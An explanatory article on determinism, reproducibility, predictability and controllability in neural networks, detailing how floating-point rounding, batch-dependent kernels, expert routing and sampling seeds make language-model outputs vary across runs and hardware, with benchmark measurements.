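# Determinism, reproducibility and controllability of neural networks

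## What do determinism, reproducibility and controllability mean?

A neural network is a computer program that turns an input into an output through a long series of multiplications and additions. The numbers it multiplies by, called weights, are set earlier, during training. People who argue about how far anyone can rely on such programs often use one of two arguments. One is that a network is deterministic arithmetic, so its makers can know what it will do and control it. The other is that a chatbot can give different answers when asked the same question twice, so nobody can control it.

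Both arguments treat one property as if it implied another. The first moves from determinism (the input fixes the output) to predictability (someone can foresee the output), then to controllability (someone can bring about a chosen output). The second moves from a lack of reproducibility (a second run can give a different output) to a lack of controllability. Some official vocabularies already separate some of these properties. The international standard *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (ISO/IEC, 2022) has separate headings for reliability, controllability and predictability under the general topic of trustworthiness.

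### How a language model produces an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each run of the trained network, called a forward pass, takes the text so far and returns a score, called a logit, for every token that could come next. In symbols, z = f(w, x), where w stands for the weights, x for the text so far and z for the list of logits. The weights do not change after training, so in theory the same x always gives the same z.

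A second formula, the softmax, turns the logits into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here T is the temperature, a number that the user or the operator chooses. If there are only three possible tokens, with logits 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities at T = 1 are 66.5, 24.5 and 9.0 percent. Halving the temperature raises the first token's probability to 86.7 percent, and doubling it lowers that probability to 50.6 percent. As T approaches zero, the top token's probability approaches 100 percent. The formula is undefined at zero, so software treats "temperature zero" as a separate rule, called greedy decoding, which always takes the highest-scoring token.

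At any higher temperature, the program draws a token at random according to the probabilities. The randomness usually comes from a pseudo-random generator, a formula that repeatedly turns one stored number into the next to produce a sequence that looks random. A toy generator might multiply the stored number by 5, add 3, and keep the remainder after division by 16. Starting from 7, called the seed, it always gives 6, 1, 8, 11, 10 and so on. To pick a token, the program lays the probabilities end to end between 0 and 1, divides the generated number by 16, and chooses the token whose interval contains the result. With the three tokens above at T = 1, the numbers 6, 1 and 8 all select the first token, while 11 becomes 0.6875 and selects the second. The program then appends the chosen token to the text and runs the next forward pass on the longer text.

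If the seed counts as part of the input, a sampled answer is therefore as determined as a greedy one. *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026), which presents a system for running language models repeatably, bases its proof on this fact, treating sampling as a deterministic function of the logits and the sampler's stored state. If a chat service draws a new seed for each request and doesn't show it, the answers will vary even if the rest of the computation repeats perfectly.

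### Determinism

A system is deterministic if any two runs with equal complete inputs give equal outputs. Most of the difficulty is in deciding what counts as complete. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism* defines determinism for the whole world: the way things are at one time, together with the laws of nature, fixes the way things go afterwards. In its example, Mary looks up at night, notices a bright blue star, and decides to stay outside a little longer. The starlight entered the solar system only a day earlier, so a perfect description of the solar system a month before would not have fixed her decision. Fixing it would take a description of everything within one light-month, along with a statement that the description omits nothing that could interfere.

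The same problem arises on a smaller scale in computers. A company that serves a language model to the public processes many users' requests together in batches. The batch size can change the order in which the hardware adds numbers, and because computers round each intermediate result, a different order can give a slightly different sum. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 article from the AI company Thinking Machines, explains that such a server returns exactly the same outputs when given exactly the same set of requests, so its operator can fairly call it deterministic. But each user supplies only one of those requests and cannot see the others, so a user can get different answers to the same prompt. When Thinking Machines ran one prompt 1,000 times with greedy decoding, it got 80 different answers.

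The operator and the user agree on the facts but count different things as input, and whether the network is deterministic depends on which inputs are listed. Almost any computation is deterministic if the list is long enough. It could include the state of the memory, the version of every software library, and even a stray particle that flips a bit in the chip. But calling a computation deterministic becomes less useful as the list grows, because nobody records most of what is on it, let alone sets it at will.

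### Reproducibility

A system is reproducible if executions that the experimenter regards as the same give the same output. The output of a deterministic system is a function F(x, h), where x is the part of the input that the experimenter holds fixed and h is everything else, such as other users' requests, leftover data in memory and the model of the chip. Reproducibility then means that F(x, h) = F(x, h′) for all values h and h′ that actually occur. A deterministic system is therefore not reproducible if h varies in a way that changes the output. A system with a random component can still be reproducible if the randomness does not affect its output. For example, a sorting program may choose at random which items to compare first and still return the same sorted list.

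Qin and colleagues formally define "deterministic inference", where "inference" means running a trained model. They fix the weights, the number formats and every feature of the platform that can affect values. Any two requests with the same prompt and the same initial sampler state must then receive bitwise identical logits and identical tokens at every output position that both requests reach. The server may start in a different state for each request, holding other requests or stored results from earlier ones. In the terms used above, this is a strong form of reproducibility because it has to hold across all those values of h. The definition doesn't require that a request ever finish or that the answer be right, so a server that computed the same wrong logits every time would satisfy it.

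Runs can agree to different degrees. The strictest grade is bitwise reproducibility, where every number agrees to the last binary digit. A weaker grade requires only identical text. Under greedy decoding, for example, logits of 2.00 and 1.00 can become 2.01 and 0.99 without changing the text, because the same token still has the highest logit. Distributional reproducibility is weaker still. Single answers differ, but repeated runs give the same statistics, such as the share of correct answers on an exam. Sampling with a fresh seed each time can generally achieve no more than this. The weakest grade requires only the same scientific conclusion, as when two laboratories report different scores but both find that one training method beats another.

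The grade someone needs depends on the use. An investigator reconstructing a disputed answer needs at least identical text, while a researcher comparing average scores needs only identical statistics. Thinking Machines consider it defeatist to accept the looser grades everywhere on the ground that language models are probabilistic anyway, and there is a good reason to agree with them. Sampling adds randomness with known probabilities, which a fixed seed removes, but the variation from batching has no stated probabilities and remains even when the seed is fixed.

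The wider scientific literature has its own three terms, which describe who repeats the work and with what materials.

- Research is repeatable, according to the University of Arizona's *Repeatability in Computer Science*, if a rerun with the same method in the same environment gives the same results.
- Reproducibility, for the National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019), means consistent results from the same input data, code and conditions of analysis.
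- Replicability, in the same work, means consistent results across studies of one question that each collected their own data.

Older papers need some care because computer scientists used to use "reproduced" and "replicated" the other way round. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society that awards badges to papers whose results others have confirmed, swapped its definitions in 2020 to match other fields. ACM's *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020) explains that "reproduced" now means a different team got the result with the original authors' materials, and "replicated" means a different team got it with its own materials. Badges up to May 14, 2020 follow the old usage.

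None of these terms specifies how closely results must agree. ACM refers only to a "stated precision". The National Academies expect full bitwise agreement in many cases but accept a range of variation for some research questions. They list artificial intelligence among the areas where researchers are still working out what range is reasonable. They also give the same warning as Qin and colleagues, using the example of an unnoticed bug, which will cause the same error when the code is run again.

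### Predictability

Predictability depends on the observer. An output is predictable for someone with stated knowledge and computing time if that person can foresee it before the system produces it. People have confused predictability with determinism since at least the early nineteenth century, when the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace illustrated determinism with an imaginary intelligence that knows every force and position in nature and can analyse them all. Nothing in a deterministic world would be uncertain to such a being. For humans and other finite observers, however, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that predictability and determinism are "simply not logically connected at all". Some deterministic systems magnify tiny differences in their starting state so much that no feasible measurement is precise enough to forecast them. Random processes can also allow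 excellent forecasts. Nobody can reliably predict a single fair coin toss, but in a million tosses the share of heads will almost certainly lie between 49.8 and 50.2 percent.

An engineer who has a neural network's weights, the full input and a faster machine can run a copy and read the answer early. This satisfies the definition only in a weak sense, because the engineer has to produce the answer to learn it. A user without the weights cannot do even this. When people say that nobody can predict what a network will do, they often mean that nobody can tell without running it. Predictability also depends on how detailed the prediction is. It may be easy to predict that a model will answer a French question in French, but hard to predict a single sentence of the reply.

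Even for Laplace's intelligence, predictability also depends on whether the system receives the prediction. Ismael's *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences* considers a device built to act against any prediction of its behaviour that it receives. A simple example is a lamp with a sensor, wired to stay off when the forecast is "on" and to light up when the forecast is "off". The lamp is entirely deterministic, yet every forecast that reaches its sensor is false. A forecaster can avoid this problem by keeping the forecast private. A claim of predictability should therefore specify whether the prediction feeds back into the system.

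### Controllability

In control theory, the mathematics of steering systems, a system is controllable on a set of targets if, for every starting state and every target in the set, some allowed input takes the system from that state to that target. *GenCtrl* (Cheng, Amo Alonso et al., 2026), a toolkit, applies this definition to conversations with a model. The starting state is the opening prompt, and the inputs are the user's later messages. The output is a measurement of the reply, such as its length or a formality score. The reachable set from an opening prompt contains every output value that some series of allowed messages can produce by a given turn. The model is controllable on a target set if, at some turn, the reachable set equals the target set for every opening prompt.

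This definition does not mention determinism. Cheng and colleagues describe a dialogue as a stochastic system, meaning one that involves chance. They also observe that existing methods for steering models assume controllability.

In the definition of controllability, "for every starting state" means that one successful prompt isn't enough, since it only shows that one target is reachable from one starting state. "Allowed" means that controllability depends on which inputs a person can use. A chat user can only write messages, whereas a developer can also change the weights, so a model may be controllable by the developer but not by the user. "There exists" means only that a suitable input exists, even if nobody knows how to find it. Cheng and colleagues deliberately study only what is possible and leave aside how to choose the input.

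They treat calibration, the match between the requested output and the actual output, as a separate matter. If a model always writes twice as many sentences as the user requests, a user can get ten sentences by asking for five, so the target is reachable, but the calibration is poor.

The standards literature uses "controllability" in a different sense. ISO/IEC's *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024) defines it as the property that lets an outside controller, human or otherwise, intervene in a system's functioning. The system must be able to show its state to the controller, and to accept and carry out instructions that change that state. A model with a status light and a working off switch largely meets these conditions, even if no prompt can get a correct answer out of it. Calling a system "controllable" is therefore ambiguous unless the speaker specifies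 which sense is meant. The standard also gives uncertainty about how AI systems will behave as a reason why controllability is important, whereas the second of the two popular arguments treats that uncertainty as proof that control is impossible.

A distinction from the debate on free will challenges the first popular argument. "Causation and control are not the same thing," writes Dennett (2019) in *Autonomy, Consciousness, and Freedom*, and he illustrates this with remote control and ballistic trajectories. The charge and the angle of the barrel cause a cannonball's whole flight, yet nobody steers it once it has left the gun. With a radio-controlled drone, an operator can correct the course throughout the flight. Dennett is writing about people's ability to control themselves, which he holds to be independent of both determinism and indeterminism.

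### Three small systems

A system can be deterministic and predictable without being controllable, which is easier to see in a clock than in a neural network. Consider a sealed clock with no knob for setting it. It counts the 43,200 seconds of a twelve-hour cycle, adding one each second and starting again at the end. The clock is deterministic, and anyone who has seen it once can predict its readings for as long as it keeps running. It is also completely uncontrollable, because its starting position and the elapsed time fix its reading, and no input can change it. Someone who wants it to show noon can only wait. Adding a setting knob would make the clock controllable and leave it as deterministic as before.

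A pseudo-random generator is also deterministic, and anyone who keeps the seed can repeat its output exactly. The toy generator described earlier is easy to predict because each number it outputs is its entire stored state. A cryptographic generator hides its state. A 256-bit seed has about 10⁷⁷ possible values, and as far as anyone knows, an observer who has only past outputs can do no better than guess the next one. With unlimited computing time the observer could predict it, so the definition of predictability has to mention time as well as knowledge.

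An input that produces a desired output can exist and still be impossible to find in practice. Suppose someone can choose the seed for the same generator and wants the output to begin with a particular pattern of 20 bits. They should find a suitable seed in about a million tries. For a pattern of 200 bits, an enormous number of suitable seeds almost certainly exist, but no feasible search would find one.

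The last system is a draughty room with a thermostat that can both heat and cool. Each minute, draughts and people coming and going push the temperature up or down by a random amount of at most 0.2 degrees. The thermostat measures the temperature, compares it with the setting, and corrects the difference by up to one degree a minute. ISO/IEC defines control in engineering as this loop of measuring, comparing and correcting. No two days give the same temperature record, but a room at 15 degrees with the dial at 21 will be within 0.2 degrees of the setting after eight minutes at most, and will stay there. The same holds for other starting temperatures and settings, given enough time. Without the thermostat, the random pushes could move the temperature by as much as 20 degrees in 100 minutes.

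The thermostat controls the room's temperature to within a tolerance, which Cheng and colleagues also allow for continuous measurements. This control depends on the strength of the equipment, and the thermostat could no longer hold the temperature if draughts could shift it by more than a degree a minute. It does not depend on forecasting the draughts. If anything, prediction depends on control here, since the room's temperature at noon is easy to predict only because the thermostat is working.

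Programmers build similar loops around language models. A program can test each answer, for instance by checking whether generated code runs, and ask again if the test fails. If each sampled answer has a 30 percent chance of passing, independently of the others, then at least one of ten attempts passes 97 percent of the time. With greedy decoding and bitwise reproducibility, the model would return the same answer each time, so if the first attempt failed, all ten would fail.

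## Why can the same prompt give different answers when sampling is switched off?

With greedy decoding, two runs of the same prompt can give different texts only if their logits differ. On a busy server, the logits often differ slightly because the batch size can change the order in which the hardware adds numbers. This usually has no effect on the text, but occasionally two tokens have almost the same score and the small difference changes which one is chosen.

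### Rounding and the order of addition

Computers store a network's numbers in floating-point form, a binary version of scientific notation. Each number has a sign, an exponent for its scale, and a mantissa for its digits. For example, NVIDIA's *Floating Point and IEEE 754* (2026), a white paper from the chipmaker, breaks −192 down into a negative sign, an exponent of 7 and a fractional part of 0.5, because 192 = 2⁷ × 1.5. The mantissa has a fixed number of bits, so the computer has to round any number that needs more. Three formats are common in neural networks:

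| Format | Exponent bits | Mantissa bits | Next number above 1 | Largest number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 8 | 23 | 1.00000012 | about 3.4 × 10³⁸ |
| FP16 | 5 | 10 | 1.00098 | 65,504 |
| BF16 | 8 | 7 | 1.0078 | about 3.4 × 10³⁸ |

FP16 and BF16 take half the memory of FP32. BF16, a common choice for running language models, covers the same range as FP32 but keeps only two or three significant decimal digits. For example, FP32 stores 1.00012 almost exactly, while both 16-bit formats store it as 1 (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025, *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*).

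Rounding makes the result of a floating-point sum depend on how the terms are grouped, so floating-point addition is not associative. Suppose a computer rounds every result to three significant digits and has to add 1000, 4 and 4. If it adds 1000 and 4 first, it rounds 1004 to 1000, and adding the second 4 gives 1000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, then adds 1000 and rounds the exact total, 1008, to 1010.

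The same thing happens in BF16 with 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1, another of Yuan and colleagues' examples. The two small numbers add up to 0.0043, which is more than half the gap between 1 and the next BF16 number, so the total rounds up to 1.0078. If they are added to 1 one at a time, each is rounded away and the total stays at 1. FP32 gives the same result in both orders here, but with 0.1, −0.1 and 0.2 its two results differ in the last bits. Longer sums have more possible results. Thinking Machines took four numbers between 10⁻¹⁰ and 1, along with their negatives, and added all eight in 10,000 random orders. The exact sum is zero, but they got 102 different totals, all extremely close to zero.

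This rounding is deterministic. The IEEE 754 standard fixes the result of each addition, and NVIDIA notes that a given summing method gives the same answer on every system that follows the standard. Methods that add the same numbers in a different order can give different answers. For example, a simple loop computes ((p₁ + p₂) + p₃) + p₄, while a method suited to parallel hardware computes (p₁ + p₂) + (p₃ + p₄). Rounding alone therefore can't explain why a server gives two answers to the same prompt, because something must also change the order of addition between runs.

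### How a GPU adds up a long list

Most language models run on GPUs, chips with many cores that work at the same time. A program that runs on a GPU is called a kernel. Suppose a kernel has to add 100 numbers using many cores. One method is the atomic add, in which each core adds its number to a shared total as soon as it is ready. The hardware guarantees that every number is added, but the order depends on which cores finish first, so the same kernel can give different results on the same input.

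The other method is a split reduction. The kernel divides the 100 numbers into five groups of twenty, and five cores each add up one group in a fixed order. A last step adds the five subtotals, also in a fixed order, so the result doesn't depend on which core finishes first. In an article on its CUDA libraries, NVIDIA describes a fixed tree of this kind as the default for sums, and guarantees bit-for-bit identical results when the input, the GPU and the launch configuration (how the kernel divides its work) are the same. Programmers who want more speed can choose atomic adds instead.

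A split reduction gives the same result every time if the number of groups stays the same, but a different number of groups can give a different result. On the three-digit computer, one core adding 1000, 4 and 4 in turn gets 1000. If one core takes the 1000 and another adds the two 4s, the total is 1010. The answer will therefore vary between runs if the software sometimes uses one core and sometimes two.

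### One request on a busy server

Suppose a user sends a prompt to a server that runs a model in BF16 with greedy decoding. The server processes the request in a batch with others already in progress, and the batch grows and shrinks as requests arrive and finish. This dynamic batching uses the hardware efficiently. In a test in *LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026), a server's throughput rose from 845 to 931 tokens a second when an eleventh request joined the ten in progress.

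For each request, the model represents its newest token as a list of several thousand numbers. The server stacks these lists as the rows of a matrix and multiplies this matrix by matrices of weights. Each number in the result is a sum of thousands of products. The kernel divides the result into rectangular tiles and gives each tile to a core, which normally computes every sum in its tile from beginning to end.

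A small batch may not produce enough tiles to keep all the cores busy. In an example from Thinking Machines, even a result of 1,024 by 1,024 numbers contains only 64 tiles of the usual size, too few to occupy a modern GPU. The software can then split each sum among several cores, a technique called split-K, where K is the number of terms in the sum. It can also switch to a different hardware instruction, which may add the terms in another order. Each number in the user's row might therefore be computed as one long sum when the server is busy and as several partial sums when it is quiet.

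A kernel is batch-invariant if each row's result is bitwise identical regardless of the number or contents of the other rows in the batch. Matrix multiplication has this property mathematically, but most fast kernels don't. According to *Numerical accuracy* (2026), part of the documentation for the machine-learning library PyTorch, the first result in a batched multiplication is not guaranteed to be bitwise identical to the result of the same multiplication done alone.

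Thinking Machines demonstrated this by multiplying one row by a matrix, first alone and then as the first of 2,048 rows. The largest difference between the two results was 1,669.25. This was an extreme case, because the matrices held numbers from −1,000 to 1,000, and huge positive and negative terms cancelled. Each result would still repeat exactly whenever the script ran on the same GPU and software.

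Batch size usually matters here, not the text of the other requests in the batch. Gond and colleagues note that a standard matrix kernel gives a row the same result wherever it sits in a batch of a given size. Numbers from other requests never enter that row's sums.

### The sensitive operations

Three operations in a language model add up many numbers, so their order of addition can change: matrix multiplication, RMSNorm and attention. Operations that handle each number separately have no order of addition.

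RMSNorm keeps the numbers inside the network at a manageable size. It divides each of the n numbers in a token's list by the list's root mean square, √((x₁² + x₂² + … + xₙ²) / n), and multiplies the result by a learned weight. This requires adding several thousand squares. In a large batch, each core can do the whole sum for one token. In a small batch, that would leave some cores idle, so a fast kernel may split each token's sum across several cores, which changes the order in which the squares are added.

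Attention lets a token use information from earlier tokens by adding up contributions from each of them, so its sums get longer as the text grows. While the model is writing, each request has only one new token at a time, so the software often has to split the earlier text into pieces to keep the GPU busy. It might split 1,000 tokens into four pieces of 250, for example. If it chooses the number of pieces to fill the available cores, that number will depend on how much other work the GPU has.

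Attention can also depend on how the server has divided up the user's own text. Servers store intermediate results for earlier tokens in the KV cache. Thinking Machines give the example of a kernel that works in blocks of 32 tokens when 80 tokens are in the cache and 48 are new. Handling the two parts separately takes five blocks, three for the cached tokens and two for the new ones, while handling all 128 tokens together takes four. The same text can therefore give slightly different logits depending on how much of it was already in the cache.

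Large models that run across several GPUs also have to add up partial results from each one. One common method passes these results around a ring of GPUs, and Gond and colleagues list it as not batch-invariant.

### From the last bit to a different word

The final rounding to 16 bits can enlarge these differences. According to PyTorch's documentation, matrix multiplications on 16-bit numbers usually keep their running totals in FP32. This makes the results more accurate but not repeatable. Two FP32 totals that differ only in their last bit can fall on opposite sides of a rounding boundary, and rounding to BF16 then leaves them a whole BF16 step apart.

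Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, measured these steps by running the same texts through Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small open model, alone and in a batch of 32. In BF16, the logit margin (the difference between the two highest logits) was unchanged at half of the positions. At the others, it changed by at least 0.0625, the distance between neighbouring BF16 numbers from 8 to 16. Each extra mantissa bit halves this distance, and the smallest change shrank accordingly. It was 8 (2³) times smaller in FP16, which has three more mantissa bits than BF16, and a further 8,192 (2¹³) times smaller in FP32, which has thirteen more than FP16.

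If no logit moves by more than ε, the margin between the top two can shrink by at most 2ε, because the highest can fall by ε while the second rises by ε. A token that leads by more than 2ε therefore stays on top. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty tested 32,640 positions in FP16 and found that the batch of 32 changed the top token at 62 of them. The margin was below 0.05 at all 62, although only 4.3 percent of all positions had a margin that small.

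Yuan and colleagues give an example of a near-tie in BF16. On one hardware configuration, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75 percent and "have" 43.91 percent. On another, "have" had 46.65 percent and "know" 46.64 percent, so greedy decoding chose "have" instead. At temperature 1, the difference between two logits is the natural logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, which is 0.125 for the first pair and almost zero for the second. Neighbouring BF16 numbers between 16 and 32 are 0.125 apart, so for logits in that range, a lead of nearly six percentage points can be a single rounding step.

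Some changes bring in a token ranked below the top two. *MarginGate* (Chu, Zhou and Zhang, 2026) compared runs of five models at different batch sizes. For four models, the token that replaced the original choice was always among the top three. For the fifth, a small model trained to reason at length, about 10 percent of the replacements ranked below the top 50, which a simple near-tie can't explain.

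Each generated token becomes part of the input to the next forward pass, so once two runs produce different tokens, their later inputs differ too. Gond and colleagues generated 512 tokens for each of 350 requests, first one at a time and then under dynamic batching. The two versions typically matched for hundreds of tokens. After the first difference, most pairs differed again almost immediately.

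Chu and colleagues found no build-up of rounding errors before the first different token, although Yuan and colleagues describe errors building up over a long answer until they change a word. Chu and colleagues measured how far the contents of the KV cache were from those of a reference run. The distance stayed flat until the first different token, then jumped by a factor of at least 12 in all five models. A longer answer still has more chances to diverge, but mainly because it contains more near-ties.

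### One thousand answers about Richard Feynman

With sampling switched off, Thinking Machines gave the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B, a large open model. The model produced 80 different answers, each 1,000 tokens long, and the most common one appeared only 78 times.

All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, including the words "Feynman was born on May 11, 1918, in". At the 103rd token, 992 of them continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". This first split produced only two groups, so later splits within them must have produced the rest of the 80 versions.

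Thinking Machines then replaced the standard kernels with batch-invariant ones, which run more slowly, and repeated the experiment. All 1,000 answers were identical. This is much stronger evidence than the variation alone, because they changed only the property they thought was responsible.

### Random threads or changing load?

Until 2025, the usual explanation was that GPUs run many threads (parallel strands of a program) at once, and that these finish in an unpredictable order. In Yuan and colleagues' version, "thread scheduling" determines the order in which numbers are added. Horace He of Thinking Machines quotes a passage from the same discussion as an example of what he calls the "concurrency + floating point" hypothesis, and argues that the main cause is something else.

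His first piece of evidence is a test. If thread order determined the result, multiplying the same two large matrices repeatedly on a GPU should sometimes give different answers. He did this 1,000 times, and the results were identical to the last bit. He argues that this is because the forward pass of a typical language model contains no atomic adds. There is usually enough work for each core to compute whole sums, and where there isn't, a split reduction is almost as fast as atomic adds. The forward pass therefore gives identical results for the same batch, but the load on the server varies, which changes the batch size and with it the order of addition.

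Later measurements support He's explanation. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty ran every text alone twice before putting it in a batch, and the two solo runs always chose the same tokens. Batches of 16, 32 and 64 gave exactly the same error statistics, which suggests that the software used one summing method for all three. The effect of batching also depended on text length. In BF16 tests on one GPU with texts of 384 tokens, batches of 8 and 16 changed the logit margin at more than half of the positions, while a batch of 32 changed it at none. With texts of 512 tokens, no batch size they tried had any effect. Differences that vanish completely at particular sizes are much more likely to come from software that selects a summing method by size than from threads finishing in random order.

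In their tests on Apple's graphics software, the operation that varied with batch size on NVIDIA hardware gave bit-identical results. The variation therefore comes from how programmers have written the kernels, and floating-point arithmetic does not make it inevitable.

Yuan and colleagues' experiments don't contradict He either. The researchers found that accuracy on tests could change with the batch size, the number of GPUs and the type of GPU. Changing these would alter the order of addition even if the threads always finished in the same order. Their evidence that low precision makes models sensitive to the order of addition is sound whichever explanation of why the order changes is right.

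The older explanation is still correct for some software. *Stochastic CHAOS*, a 2026 paper that defends variability in language models, accepts batching as a primary cause but also lists kernels with atomic operations as a source. According to Intel's *Numerical Reproducibility*, some routines in the company's mathematics library can give slightly different results from run to run on the same inputs unless the programmer turns on a special mode. Horace He also says that some GPU kernels are nondeterministic, including a common one used in training. His claim is about the forward pass on typical inference servers, where the evidence favours it.

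The notation F(x, h) also fits a server that its operator can call deterministic even though its users get varying answers. The batch size is part of h, and it might be two when a user sends a prompt at 3 a.m. and forty when the user sends it again at noon, so the answers can differ. If the operator replayed either batch exactly, it would produce the same bits again.

The same reasoning applies to servers that use ordinary processors or other AI chips, because they also handle requests in batches. Someone who runs a model at home, one request at a time with the same software and settings, should normally get the same greedy answer every time. A different GPU or a software update could still change the answer.

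### Models that choose between experts

Many large models, including Qwen3-235B, use a design called mixture of experts. Some of their layers contain many small networks, called experts, and a router scores them for each token and selects only the top few. A rounding difference can also change which experts are selected, if the last one chosen and the first one left out have almost the same score. The token then goes through different weights, which can change its logits by much more than a rounding step.

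Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers*, measured how often the routers in Qwen3-30B-A3B choose different experts for the same text. They generated answers to 2,048 mathematics problems with one program, then ran the same text through a second program used for training. About 10 percent of the routers' choices differed between the two programs, and 94 percent of tokens went to a different expert in at least one layer.

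These figures compare two separate programs, so they don't show how often changing the batch size on one server would have this effect. They do show how much routing adds to small numerical differences. The gap between the two programs' probabilities, by a standard measure of divergence, was 0.0015 for this model and 0.0006 for a smaller model without experts. When Ma and colleagues made the training program reuse the other program's choice of experts, the gap fell to 0.00075.

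Some mixture-of-experts models have a second source of variation. To spread the work evenly, they limit how many tokens each expert can accept from a group. *From Sparse to Soft Mixtures of Experts* (Puigcerver, Riquelme and colleagues, 2023) explains that when a group contains tokens from several requests, those tokens compete for places. A token can therefore be excluded from an expert because of what another user wrote. Even with exact arithmetic, such a model is deterministic for the whole batch but not for a single request.

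Batch-invariant kernels would not remove this competition. The competition probably played no part in the Feynman experiment, since changing the kernels alone made all 1,000 answers identical.

### Why a fixed seed is not enough

A fixed seed repeats the random number between 0 and 1 that a program uses to sample a token, but the range of numbers that selects each token depends on the logits.

With logits of 2, 1 and 0 and a temperature of 1, the first token's interval ends at 0.6652. If a change in batch size lowers the first logit to 1.99, the interval ends at 0.6630. A random number of 0.664 then selects the first token in one run and the second token in the other, even though the seed is the same. Greedy decoding would choose the first token in both runs, because its logit is still 0.99 higher than the second. Sampling can therefore turn a small numerical difference into a different word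 even when the top logits are not nearly tied, if the random number falls close to a boundary between intervals.

The size of the shift depends on the probability. At temperature 1, when a token's logit changes by a small amount d, its probability p changes by about p(1 − p)d. A change of 0.125 moves a probability of 50 percent by about three percentage points, but one of 99 percent by only about 0.12 points. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026), a study of several models and types of GPU, found the same pattern: probabilities between 0.2 and 0.8 varied substantially, while those near 0 or 1 hardly varied.

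Repeating a sampled answer therefore takes both a seed for the random numbers and deterministic kernels with batch-invariant serving for the logits, as *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains. With only a fixed seed, answers can still differ. For *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025), researchers requested thousands of answers from OpenAI's service with fixed seeds and found differences at only a small number of token positions.

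## How much do repeated runs differ?

Greedy decoding still picks the same token if its logit leads the next-highest by more than twice the largest change in any logit. For example, if a new batch size changes every logit by at most 0.02, a token with a lead of 0.05 will still be picked, but one with a lead of 0.03 might not be.

The outcome for the second token depends on how the logits change relative to each other. According to Du, Khan and colleagues (2026) in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, another token replaces the top one exactly when its logit gains more on the top logit than the original gap between them. If both logits rise by 0.02, the top token keeps its lead of 0.03. If the top logit falls by 0.02 and the other rises by 0.02, the other gains 0.04 and its token is chosen instead.

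Du and colleagues tested whether switches depend more on the margin or on the amount of rounding error. They ran TinyLlama, a small model, in BF16 and in FP16 on 100 school mathematics problems, and the two texts diverged on 59 of them. The rounding differences inside the network were no larger on those 59 problems than on the other 41, but the margins were much smaller. The top two tokens had exactly equal scores in BF16 at 30 of the 59 points of divergence, while the median margin at the positions they checked in the other 41 texts was about 5.9.

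### Why longer answers diverge more often

If each token has a chance p of changing, independently of the others, an answer of n tokens has a 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ chance of changing somewhere. With p = 0.1 percent, about 10 percent of 100-token answers would change, as would 63 percent of 1,000-token answers and nearly all 10,000-token answers.

The assumed rate of 0.1 percent is realistic. In Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty's FP16 test, the rate was 0.19 percent, at which 85 percent of 1,000-token answers would diverge. These estimates of how many answers diverge are probably too high because they assume independence. Some answers contain many near-ties and others very few, so fewer answers diverge than if the same number of near-ties were spread evenly.

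### Twelve ways to run the same test

Yuan and colleagues measured how much these differences affect benchmarks, the standard question sets that researchers use to compare models. They ran four models with greedy decoding on twelve configurations, combining two types of GPU (NVIDIA's L40S and A100), two or four GPUs, and batches of 8, 16 or 32. The two reasoning models, which write out long working before answering, could use up to 32,768 tokens, and the other two models could use up to 2,048.

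The five benchmarks were AIME'24, which has 30 problems from an American mathematics competition, MATH500, which has 500 mathematics problems, and the easy, medium and hard parts of LiveCodeBench, a programming test. For AIME'24, the standard deviations (a measure of the typical distance from the average) across the twelve configurations were:

| Model | Accuracy in BF16 / FP16 / FP32 (percentage points) | Answer length in BF16 / FP16 / FP32 (tokens) |
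|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (reasoning) | 9.15 / 5.74 / 0 | 9,190 / 5,990 / 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B (reasoning) | 4.60 / 6.00 / 0 | 9,349 / 7,822 / 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 / 0 / 0 | 211 / 48 / 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 / 1.30 / 0 | 119 / 50 / 0 |

The paper's abstract describes the largest effects as "up to 9% variation in accuracy" and a difference of 9,000 tokens. These are standard deviations, so the gaps between the most extreme runs were larger. On the six A100 configurations alone, the first model's BF16 scores had a standard deviation of 5.4 points and ranged from 11 to 16 correct answers out of 30, or 37 to 53 percent. The model got 13 right every time in FP32 and also with LayerCast, the researchers' method of storing weights in BF16 and computing in FP32.

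With only 30 questions, each is worth 3.3 points, so a standard deviation of 9.15 points is less than three questions, but that is still very large. If the model had an independent 50 percent chance of getting each question right, the standard deviation would be √(0.5 × 0.5 / 30), or 9.1 points. Changing the hardware under greedy decoding therefore made this model's score vary about as much as tossing a coin for each question would have. On MATH500, the same model's standard deviation in BF16 was only 1.04 points.

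The standard deviation in answer length would be 9,190 tokens if six of the twelve answers to a question were about 17,600 tokens longer than the other six. Yuan and colleagues point out that this much variation is a problem for research on shortening models' reasoning, where answer length is the main result.

The reasoning models' scores vary far more than the others' on AIME'24, partly because the two non-reasoning models got only about 11 and 4 percent of these problems right in separate runs with sampling, which left their scores little room to vary. On MATH500, which suits them better, the standard deviations of their scores in BF16 were 0.83 and 0.94 points, compared with 1.04 and 1.59 for the reasoning models. The difference in length remains large on both tests, although the lower token limit must account for some of it.

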